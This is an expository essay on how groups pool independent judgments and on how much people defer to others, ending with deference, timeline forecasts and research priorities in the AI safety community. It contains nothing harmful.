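In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), Zheng, Hong and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 per cent of them published in a field new to them, compared with 30.4 per cent in 2022, and papers in the major fields became less concentrated on a few topics. Scientists whose writing showed stronger signs of AI use moved between fields more than others. This gap widened after ChatGPT's release but existed before it, so the study can't establish that AI caused the change.

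Narrowing is easier to find when AI supplies the ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared research ideas from AI systems with human papers in the same areas and found that the AI ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out. People who use AI for help with ideas may also produce more similar work. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT made stories more creative individually but less varied as a group. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a review of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer found a small effect of this kind, which was stronger when the task left less freedom.

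These results don't contradict the studies of published papers. Scientists may use AI mostly for editing, programming or reading unfamiliar literature, which could make it easier for them to enter a new field. The experiments suggest that scientists' choices of research questions will become more alike if they start to rely on AI to make them.

Papers on unrelated subjects can share a bias, so covering a wide range of topics doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* examined the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. After ChatGPT's release, the share that reported no null results rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where AI was more popular. Other changes in those fields may have contributed. But if language models lead authors to leave out null results, a reader who combines many papers will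 overestimate how well treatments work, even if every paper is about a different disease.

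## Procedures that keep independent information in the group

People who consult the same adviser, follow the same leader or listen to the same colleagues can still give their group independent evidence if they write down their own answers first. Some procedures for pooling judgments depend on this ordering, while others try to work out afterwards how much of people's answers came from shared information.

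### Writing estimates down first

Suppose a bridge repair will take 50 weeks, and five engineers, each working alone, would estimate 35, 42, 48, 56 and 74 weeks. These estimates are off by 11 weeks on average, but their mean is 51, which is off by one week.

Now suppose the most experienced engineer speaks first and says 56, and the other four each move their estimates halfway towards hers, to 45.5, 49, 52 and 65. This makes the typical engineer more accurate but moves the group's mean to 53.5.

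If all five engineers write down their estimates before anyone speaks, they can defer to the group without losing anyone's independent information. Somebody averages the five estimates, and each engineer then adopts the average.

| Procedure | Average individual error | Error of the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody defers | 11 weeks | 1 week |
| Four move halfway towards the first speaker | 5.7 | 3.5 |
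| All write first, then adopt the mean | 1 | 1 |

The mean won't usually be this close, but by the diversity prediction theorem, adopting it never raises the members' average squared error. An engineer with good reason to think she knows more than the others can still give more weight to her own figure at the end, because the group's answer is already on paper. The group should keep the slips because its final agreement on 51 doesn't show that impressions ranged from 35 to 74.

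The procedure fails if the engineers all made the same mistake before they arrived, like the nurses with the mistaken textbook. Suppose they all trained with a manual that leaves out the ten weeks needed to get permits. They now write 25, 32, 38, 46 and 64, and all adopt the mean of 41, which is 9 weeks too low. Writing down estimates first also can't undo the effect of years of talking to each other, and members of a close community may be unable to say what they would have thought without those conversations.

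Reading about a question beforehand can also reduce what a person adds to the group's information. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2020) tracked how much public information users of Estimize.com viewed before they forecast companies' earnings. The more they viewed, the less weight they put on their own private information. This may be sensible for each user, but other users' forecasts already contain the public information and may not contain her private information.

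### Discussion and Delphi rounds

Secret answers can lead a group to the wrong choice when each person holds a different piece of the evidence. Suppose three members of a hiring committee know the same two points for Alice, and each also knows a different point for Beth. If every point counts equally, each member prefers Alice by two points to one, and a secret ballot chooses her unanimously, even though together they know three points for Beth and only two for Alice.

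These three need to discuss what each of them knows that the others don't. Tausczik and Boons's *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds* describes a large body of research on the "shared information bias", the tendency of small groups to concentrate on what their members already have in common. If the committee spends its meeting on Alice's two strengths, it will still choose her. A chair could ask members to write down their reasons as well as their votes beforehand, and start the meeting with any reason that only one person gave.

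The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, organises this exchange in writing. Experts send a coordinator their estimates, often with reasons. The coordinator returns an anonymous summary, and the experts can revise. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the median or mean of the latest estimates. Because the experts don't know who gave which estimate, a famous participant's estimate carries extra weight only if her reasons are good.

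The summary can bring herding back, because everyone sees the same figure and can move towards it at the same time, as the Zurich students did. Some versions of the procedure ask people with unusual estimates to explain them, which a busy expert can avoid by moving closer to the middle. A coordinator who keeps the first-round estimates can at least check whether people moved after somebody offered a new reason or converged without one.

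### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30 per cent. Traders reveal whether they think the price is too high or too low, and how much they will bet on it, but they don't have to explain why.

Some markets have an automated dealer that is always available to trade, using a rule that Robin Hanson designed. A trader who moves the market's probability of an event from p to q receives b ln(q/p) if the event happens and b ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] if it doesn't, where b sets the size of the stakes. The second amount is negative if she raised the probability.

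Suppose b is $100, the market is at 30 per cent, and a trader believes the probability is 45 per cent. If she moves the market to 45, she gains about $41 if the event happens and loses about $24 if it doesn't, so her expected profit is about $5. If she moves it to 60 instead, she gains about $69 or loses about $56, and her expected profit falls to about 40 cents. Her expected profit is highest when she moves the market exactly to her own estimate.

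However, she has already seen the price, so this belief is her all-things-considered view. If she decides that the other traders probably know more, she may lower her 45 per cent to 30 and not trade, and nobody will learn what she knew. The market discourages this herding because traders can profit from correcting a wrong price but not from agreeing with it.

An automated dealer seems to make a market more accurate when there are few traders. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared a market that had such a dealer with a traditional one, in which buyers and sellers trade directly with each other. In an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, the market with the dealer was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted little trading.

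### Teams that beat isolated forecasters

Forecasters should work alone if conversation only makes their errors more alike. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested whether it does in a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants forecast 199 events over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

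In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. Team members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's.

The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The table gives average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, for people who had all taken a 45-minute course in probability.

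| How people worked | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Mellers and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". The teams had received extra training in how to explain forecasts and offer useful criticism, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking. The scores also measure individual accuracy, which can improve while the group's accuracy declines, as happened with the bridge engineers.

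*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* provides better evidence about pooled forecasts, covering 261 events and more than 2,400 participants from the same project. Prices in a prediction market were more accurate than the simple mean of the forecasts people submitted directly. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market prices once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, team forecasts combined by an algorithm were the most accurate in the study. Banning discussion would therefore have been a mistake here.

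How the researchers organised the discussion may have mattered. They split the forecasters into many small teams, so one team could accept a bad argument without it reaching the others. Forecasters could also see their own scores and their team's, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate.

Teams still made mistakes together. Forecasters were asked whether a deadly clash would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. One did, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, and it surprised almost everyone. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15 and 19 per cent, respectively, would have earned the same scores.

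In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five teams of their own. These "superforecasters" averaged 0.07 in a question's last week, while ordinary trained teams averaged 0.16. They also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from ability, from effort or from working with each other.

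Atanasov and colleagues later found that crowds of elite forecasters beat ordinary crowds about three times their size. The elite crowds did about equally well whether they traded in a market or forecast in teams. But the researchers had picked the elite forecasters by their past accuracy, and they cite earlier work in which education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy.

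The tournament's questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the organisers soon learned which participants to trust. In fields where questions take decades to resolve, people have to choose whom to follow based on weaker evidence.

### Making pooled probabilities more extreme

When people have already formed their views from overlapping information, statistical methods can sometimes correct the pooled answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads, where every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Two experts each see one toss land heads, so each gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and the average of their forecasts is also two thirds.

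If both experts saw the same toss, two thirds is correct. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right answer is three quarters. Averaging gives two thirds in both cases because it treats the second expert's estimate as a repeat of the first. Forecasters correct for this by *extremizing*, or moving the pooled probability away from 50 per cent. One way is to raise the odds to a power a. Here the pooled odds are 2 to 1 and should be 3 to 1, so a is about 1.6.

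The right amount depends on how much information the experts share. If ten experts had each seen a different toss come up heads, the right forecast would be 92 per cent, but if they had all seen the same toss, it would still be 67 per cent. Someone who has only their ten identical forecasts can't tell which figure is right.

In the model behind *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), slightly extremizing a pooled forecast, which means moving it towards 0 or 1, is more likely to improve it than to harm it. But *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the best adjustment gets smaller as people share more of their information, and that the pooled forecast should sometimes move towards the middle instead. People who have talked a lot have already taken account of what the others know. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability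 Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing. If group members defer heavily to one another and the group then extremizes their average, it counts the same evidence twice.

### Asking people what others will say

Two other corrections ask each person a second question about other people's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but they were no more confident on average than those who said yes, so giving more weight to confident people didn't help.

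People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered. Suppose 60 per cent say yes, but people predicted, on average, that 75 per cent would. "No" then gets 40 per cent rather than the expected 25, so the method picks it as the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. People usually predicted a fairly even split on the general knowledge questions, which limited how much the method could improve on the majority vote.

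The artworks show how shared knowledge can make a vote less accurate. Professionals know that most art is cheap, so each of them sensibly leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that one fact once for every voter. Individual professionals recognised that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000 about 30 per cent of the time, but a majority of them did so only 10 per cent of the time.

The method can also be used on questions that nobody will ever settle, such as what would have happened under a different policy. A prediction market on such a question could never pay out. Prelec and colleagues' proof that the method picks the best answer applies only to ideal respondents, and even the answer best supported by the evidence may be false if the evidence is misleading. A dishonest person can help her favourite answer by predicting that few will choose it. The method can also fail when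 honest people underestimate how common a mistake is. If 5 per cent of people believe a conspiracy theory and everyone expects 3 per cent to, the theory is surprisingly popular, so the method selects it.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) describes a method for numerical estimates called *pivoting*. Suppose a bicycle shop will sell 140 bicycles this year. Its many employees all know that it sold 100 last year, and each also has a private clue about this year's sales. The clues err independently and average 140. Each employee sensibly gives equal weight to last year's figure and her own clue, so the average forecast is 120. Asking more employees wouldn't raise it, because last year's figure has half the weight in every forecast.

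Each employee then guesses the average of the others' forecasts. She doesn't know the others' clues, so her best guess is that those clues average the same as her own forecast, typically 120. She expects the others to combine their clues with last year's 100, so she typically guesses 110. The gap between 120 and 110 shows which way the private clues point. The simplest version of pivoting raises the average forecast by this gap, to 130.

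*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes moving it by twice the gap, which gives 140 here. In general, the right multiple is 1/(pw), where p is the share of people with private clues and w is the weight they give them. The organiser rarely knows either number, but Rilling proves that, in this model, moving by twice the gap never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple mean.

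He tested both versions on data from 12 experiments. The table shows how much some of the typical errors fell compared with the simple mean.

| Task | Moving by the gap | Moving by twice the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| Prices of groceries | 7% | 13% |
| General knowledge (five sets of questions) | 4% to 14% | 8% to 25% |
| Bias of a coin, when everyone has private information | 29% | 30% |
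| Winners of basketball games (round of 64) | 1% | 1% |

Doubling the gap beat the simple mean in all 12 experiments, although the improvement in two of them could easily have been chance. The largest gains, of 27 and 30 per cent, came in two of the three coin experiments, which Palley and Soll designed to mimic different ways of sharing information. In the third, everyone with private information had the same private information, and the gain was only 8 per cent. Pivoting also helped less when the coin almost always landed the same way.

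Pivoting wouldn't have helped the engineers with the faulty manual. None of them knew about the permits, so their guesses of one another's estimates would also have averaged about 41, leaving no gap to base a correction on. These methods can recover information that the average doesn't reflect only if some members have it.

### Keeping several lines of research going

Somebody has to try something new to get information that nobody has yet, and models of research communities suggest many ways to encourage this. Wu and O'Connor reject most of them as policy. They think slowing communication between scientists would withhold useful results and help only on hard problems. They also argue that encouraging stubbornness or biased reasoning could leave a field permanently divided, and that letting a dominant group ignore marginalised colleagues would be unjust and would harm the dominant group too.

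Wu and O'Connor would rather have funders coordinate research. A funder could put most of its money into the leading approach and reserve smaller amounts for others, while other funders look for approaches it has left out. Where changing direction requires expensive equipment or retraining, long-term grants could protect a few laboratories that already work on an unpopular approach. Researchers in those laboratories are less likely to discover anything, so Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating them for the risk.

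A central funder could also spread its mistakes across a whole field. Wu and O'Connor acknowledge that experts often disagree deeply about which theories are promising. They suggest that funders could then choose partly by lottery, giving better-rated proposals a higher chance. If 20 proposals for an unpopular approach all fall just below the usual cut-off, a strict ranking funds none of them. A lottery that gave each an independent 10 per cent chance would fund two on average, and at least one about 88 per cent of the time.

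Wu and O'Connor report no results from an actual lottery, so this argument doesn't show that lotteries work. They also cite a warning that a lottery may preserve the funding gap between black and white scientists if weak applications are screened out first, because the gap can already appear in the screening.

Wu and O'Connor also want companies to share more of their research. Businesses fund 72 per cent of research and development in the United States, and they can learn from published work while keeping their own results private. Having to publish immediately might discourage them from doing the research, so Wu and O'Connor suggest a delay or patent protection. They also recommend promoting the work of marginalised scholars. In Wu's model these scholars learn more than the people who ignore them, so others would benefit from listening to them. The models support this policy only indirectly,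 but Wu and O'Connor consider it cheap, low-risk and fair.

The advice against limiting communication has an exception when rival teams are checking a result. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked in isolation, each using its own method to produce an image of a black hole, and compared their images only at the end. The images were similar, and the teams couldn't have copied one another's mistakes. But isolation protected them only from errors in processing, because a fault in the observations could have affected every image.

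The procedure also required four teams to make images of the same object, and none could use another's improvements until the end. Such procedures usually duplicate work and delay results. This is trivial when five engineers write down a number, but much more serious when a laboratory works for years on an approach that turns out to be worse.

In medicine, prolonging disagreement may harm patients. Under research ethics, doctors may not enroll patients in a trial when they already believe one of the treatments is inferior. If doctors disagree, a funder can support each doctor in testing the treatment she prefers, but if almost all of them agree, it may be unethical to keep testing the unpopular treatment. Prolonged disagreement can also help people with something to hide. Wu and O'Connor describe how tobacco interests funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a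 main cause of lung disease.

How much of this downside is worth accepting depends on the problem. If one experiment can decide between two theories, there is little reason to keep a large group working on each. But a drug that does nothing alone may work very well when combined with another treatment, and nobody will discover this if everyone stops studying the drug. Funders have to decide before they know which kind of problem they face.

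## Deference in the AI safety community

Funders of AI safety research face an especially hard version of this choice. The field studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows how much time is left or which approaches could work. Few of the field's main questions have been resolved, so newcomers can't judge people by their track records. Many defer to people who have thought about the subject for longer, and some people in the field think they defer too much.

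### How much people defer

FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, published interviews with 17 AI safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Four of them said that people in the field think too little for themselves, and that some are too ready to adopt the views of a few figures, such as Yudkowsky, the researcher Paul Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. Jamie Bernardi said that relying so much on so few people's judgment is more worrying now that the field has a say in AI policy.

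The figure of four out of 17 is hard to interpret because not every interview covered every topic, so some of the other 13 may agree. Nobody from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, took part, although many participants criticised it. The experts also disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time, while four leaned towards something quite different. But the interviewer had asked them to avoid deferring to others, so their answers were closer to independent impressions, and their all-things-considered views may have been more alike.

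Deference is a particular worry in forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, called timelines. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked it out for themselves, and that everything the community knows about the question might come from about ten people. If the rest treat one another's dates as independent, they will think they have much more evidence than they do.

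Suppose a hundred people each repeat one of ten independent forecasts, and each forecast has a typical error of 15 years. Someone who takes them for a hundred independent judges will expect their average to be off by 1.5 years. If ten people repeat each forecast, the average has a typical error of 4.7 years. If half the people repeat the most popular forecast and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the typical error is 7.9 years, and the average is as accurate as that of 3.6 independent judges.

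In October 2022, Clarke then surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the field, and had written a long report on timelines. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo and Holden Karnofsky came next.

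Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who names all three may not have three independent sources. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average of their three forecasts would be about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent ones.

The survey may understate how much people defer. Respondents volunteered, and a commenter suggested that people with their own views had more reason to answer, because having them is "cool". Those who named a less famous forecaster may have been relying on someone who relied on Cotra. Respondents also had to decide how much thought makes a borrowed opinion their own. Since they only ranked their sources, a person who gave Cotra nearly all the weight looks the same as one who gave her slightly more than anyone else.

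Neither FAR AI nor Clarke measured how correlated people's errors are. Nor did they trace chains of deferral by asking each person whom she relied on, then asking those people the same question, and so on. So although there is reasonable evidence that people in the field defer, these studies can't show how much deferring raises or lowers their accuracy.

People can defer to a consensus that doesn't exist. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) describes a survey of about 125 researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The researchers gave their own opinions and guessed what their colleagues thought. They generally did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did.

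Suppose each researcher would estimate on her own that AGI is ten years away, but thinks her colleagues expect it in five. If she gives the two figures equal weight, she will say seven and a half. A newcomer will then hear shorter estimates than anyone would have given alone, and may take them as confirmation that AGI is near. AE Studio did not test whether this happens. People who expect AGI soon may simply talk about it more, making short timelines seem more common than they are. The researchers were much better at guessing which lines of research their colleagues favoured than at guessing their timelines, so they did know some of one another's opinions.

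### Money and informal leaders

The field's funding is also concentrated. One participant estimated in 2026 that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies more than half of it. A foundation that large can influence opinions without trying to, because applicants have to guess what it wants to fund and others may mistake its priorities for the community's.

AE Studio found a possible sign of this in a second survey, of about 250 members of the effective altruism movement who did not work on technical alignment. Members expected others in the movement to consider AI and other threats to humanity's survival the most promising causes, but they gave higher ratings to global health and animal welfare themselves. Funding was closer to the priorities members expected others to have than to their own. AE Studio suggests that members had taken the funders' priorities to be those of the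 whole community.

Some people in the field say that it no longer has recognised leaders and that influence now passes informally through the AI company Anthropic, the researchers who meet at an office called Constellation, and the field's main funder. Having several sources of influence might make the field more accurate if they made different mistakes, but people who eat lunch together and move between the same few employers may make the same ones. Informal influence is also harder to check. Critics know whose reasons to examine when a committee recommends a line of research, but they may not know when an idea becomes fashionable through conversations among influential people.

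It can be hard to tell whether leaders agree independently or because a few of them have influenced the rest. Before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026, the organisers surveyed people they described as leaders and key thinkers, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Of these, 43 wanted the community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike and had put memos urging this priority on the reading list. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent. If the organisers had collected every answer before sending out anything to read, there would have been no dispute about whether the memos had influenced the answers.

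### One set of measurements behind three estimates

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Anthropic each said that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. Their interests differ, so someone who heard the figure from all three might think they had confirmed one another's findings.

But all three figures are based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks, mostly in software, and compares the results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. By METR's definition, a model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The UK institute's estimate of 4.2 months uses a stricter METR measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time. The AI Futures Project gave a range of 4 to 4.5 months, and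 Anthropic said "roughly every four months".

The organisations' agreement is useful evidence that none of them made a mistake in fitting the trend. But they all used METR's measurements, so their agreement is no evidence that METR chose representative tasks or timed people correctly.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the time horizons of some recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction makes little difference to the trend. Suppose the time horizon had doubled six times in two years, or once every four months. Lowering the latest value by 20 per cent would reduce the number of doublings to about 5.7, or one every 4.2 months. But everyone who used the old values made the same error, and a larger error would have misled them all in the same way.

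The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting date chosen for the trend than on who does the calculation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | almost 300-fold |

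The middle figure is 4.3 months, so METR had already published an estimate close to the one the others agreed on. The other two figures show how much people who accept the same data can still disagree.

METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours, so everyone who relies on METR for the trend will have trouble at the same point. Different tasks might solve this problem, but more analyses of METR's results won't. The UK institute has tested AI models on its own cybersecurity tasks and found that progress has been faster than the earlier trend. Those results are a better candidate for a second opinion than the institute's analysis of METR's data.

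People with access to the same measurements can still make very different forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, the median dates for an automated coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, fell between 2028 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could expect an automated coder in 2029 and this kind of AGI in 2050 without contradiction, so the gap of about twenty years does not measure how much the two groups disagree.

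The 59 people at the 2026 meeting are a somewhat closer comparison. Their median date for an AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. Deference could explain this early date, but so could selection, because people who think such an AI is many decades away have less reason to work on AI safety. The institute's experts are not necessarily a better guide, since the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

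### Long chains and hidden sources

A commenter on Clarke's essay described tracing one chain of deferral to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter then spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others. The claim ultimately came from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later.

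This is one person's recollection, and the commenter no longer remembered what the milestone was. Still, it shows a benefit and a risk of deference. The dozen people were right because they trusted someone who knew more, and they might have done worse on their own. But anyone who treated them as a dozen independent forecasters would have been far too confident.

An opinion can also change or go out of date as people pass it on. If each person in a chain has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on correctly, the fifth will pass on the original version only 59 per cent of the time. If each of the five steps takes three months, the last person hears the opinion 15 months late. By then, the tasks that AI can do would be more than 13 times as long if their length doubles every four months.

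News coverage can distort even published forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the forecasters complained of substantial errors in news articles about their work, including one in *The Guardian*, and asked readers not to assume that the articles accurately represented their views. A reader who changed her mind because of such an article may have deferred to an opinion the forecasters did not hold.

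Chains of deference are less of a problem if people say whom they are relying on. Clarke suggests that someone who relies on Cotra should say so and explain that Cotra seems to have given the question the most thought. A critic can then examine Cotra's argument instead of arguing with a vague consensus, and can check whether she still holds that view. People can also give the best argument they know for the forecast, as long as they don't pretend it persuaded them.

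Forecasters can help by publishing opinions that are closer to their own impressions. One forecaster explains in a footnote on the EA Forum page for *broad timelines* that they did this "to avoid deference cascades". The forecaster adds that opinions and impressions are hard to separate fully, because the impressions themselves come from talking to many people. According to a comment on Clarke's essay, people may also think a technical argument has persuaded them when they accepted it because they trust the speaker. They may never hear the counterarguments, since the speaker chose which arguments to present.

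One-way deference avoids double counting only if people know which of the opinions they hear already include other people's. One defence of the field is that junior people mostly defer to senior ones, while senior people try to think for themselves. This does prevent loops, in which someone hears her own opinion back from others and mistakes it for new evidence. But the farmers who announced their estimates in turn also listened only to those before them, and naive ones still counted Ann's trial hundreds of times.

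Deference to senior researchers also keeps information from reaching them. If a student notices a flaw in a famous researcher's argument but assumes the researcher must have already thought of it, the researcher stays wrong, and so do her other students.

### The argument over Yudkowsky

Much of the dispute about deference in AI safety concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the worry that AI could cause human extinction. By 2022 he was saying publicly that this was almost certain to happen. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people should give this estimate no more weight than one from any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject. He worried especially about newcomers, who may not know how much informed people disagree.

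Garfinkel listed several of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001, he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with modest computing power creating an AI that rapidly improved itself and took over the world. Since then, progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

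Garfinkel says that he picked these predictions because they look bad, and that a full review would be more favourable. This makes them much weaker evidence than randomly chosen predictions would be. Suppose that when a forecaster says she is 99 per cent sure, she is either well calibrated and right 99 per cent of the time, or overconfident and right only 70 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen prediction is 30 times as likely to be wrong if she is overconfident. But if a critic searches a hundred of these predictions for a mistake, he has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one if she is well calibrated, and will almost certainly find one if she is overconfident. Finding a mistake is then only about 1.6 times as likely if she is overconfident.

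Yudkowsky did not claim to be 99 per cent sure of all these predictions, and he presented the date for nanotechnology as a guess. The list is a good reason not to assume that his record is excellent, but it is too selective to establish how good or bad his record is.

Yudkowsky's defenders argue that a mixed record is normal for someone who opens up a new subject, and that most people with cleaner records never made a bold claim or had an important idea. This is a good reason to read him, and Garfinkel also thinks his arguments deserve attention. But noticing a danger that others have missed takes different skills from judging how likely it is. A person can trust Yudkowsky to point out possibilities worth investigating without adopting his probabilities.

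The defenders also say that the effective altruism movement has moved strongly towards his view over the years. This counts in his favour if people examined his arguments and found them convincing. But if they moved because they trusted him, they are like the villager's disciples, and their agreement mostly repeats his opinion.

Yudkowsky also influenced what people worked on. Many who followed him into the field concentrated on technical problems and put much less effort into persuading governments and the public not to build dangerous AI. In 2016, some researchers explained at length how decision theory would help people understand and control future AI systems. One of them now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, it seemed interesting, and he knew some mathematics. If many people had said this, it would have been obvious that a whole group's priorities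 depended on one man's judgment.

Critics reply that such people could have deferred less. Anyone who planned to spend a career on AI risk had time to study the main strategic questions first, and some observers objected to Yudkowsky's strategy at the time. But each of these questions could take a career to study, especially for a beginner.

Both sides may be right if researchers divide the questions among themselves. Suppose the field's strategy depends on 20 questions, and a researcher needs a year to examine one of them properly. Nobody could examine all 20 before starting work. But if a hundred researchers split the questions evenly and each examined one, every question would get five independent reviews within a year. Each researcher would still have to defer on the other 19, but to several people rather than one.

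### What deference does for a young field

Many people in AI safety are new to it. Only about 40 per cent of the alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey had been involved for two years or more. Newcomers whose ideas come from the same films and news stories probably share many errors, so reporting their first impressions would not make the group much more accurate. Everyone may gain if these newcomers listen to someone who has thought about the problem for a decade, as when biased followers listen to an unbiased leader.

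A newcomer can also treat an expert's opinion as a reason to test it for herself, as *Dangers of deference* recommends. A student who hears that a method is hopeless might look for the reason before deciding what to work on. She saves time without having to take the expert's word for it.

Large projects also need people to go along with plans they would not have chosen. An engineer can build the safety test her manager wants even if she thinks another would be better, and it helps the project if she says so. If an organisation expects its staff to share its beliefs as well as carry out its plans, it loses this information, because people who disagree will leave, keep quiet or talk themselves into agreeing.

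People who adopt others' opinions can be unprepared when circumstances change. *Dangers of deference* points out that they get the opinions without the reasoning behind them, so they don't know which new evidence should change their minds. In FAR AI's interviews, Bernardi said that AI had not developed as early thinkers expected. They had imagined an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, but recent systems owe their abilities to huge amounts of training data. Someone who had adopted the early thinkers' conclusions without knowing why they worried couldn't work out which of their arguments still applied, and would have to ask again.

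People may also choose poorly whom to follow. *Dangers of deference* warns that these problems get worse when people defer to whoever already has the most followers. Suppose two equally good researchers each start with one follower, and each newcomer picks an existing follower at random and follows the same researcher. In a large community, there is a 50% chance that one researcher will end up with more than three quarters of the followers. Anyone who joins later could easily mistake that lead for a sign of better judgment.

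### Estimates of risk and choices of research

Deference does not seem to have made the field's leaders agree about how dangerous AI is. The 59 people surveyed in 2026 gave probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent. The leaders may still share a bias. People who think the risk is negligible seldom enter the field, so the average estimate within it is probably higher than among equally well-informed people outside it.

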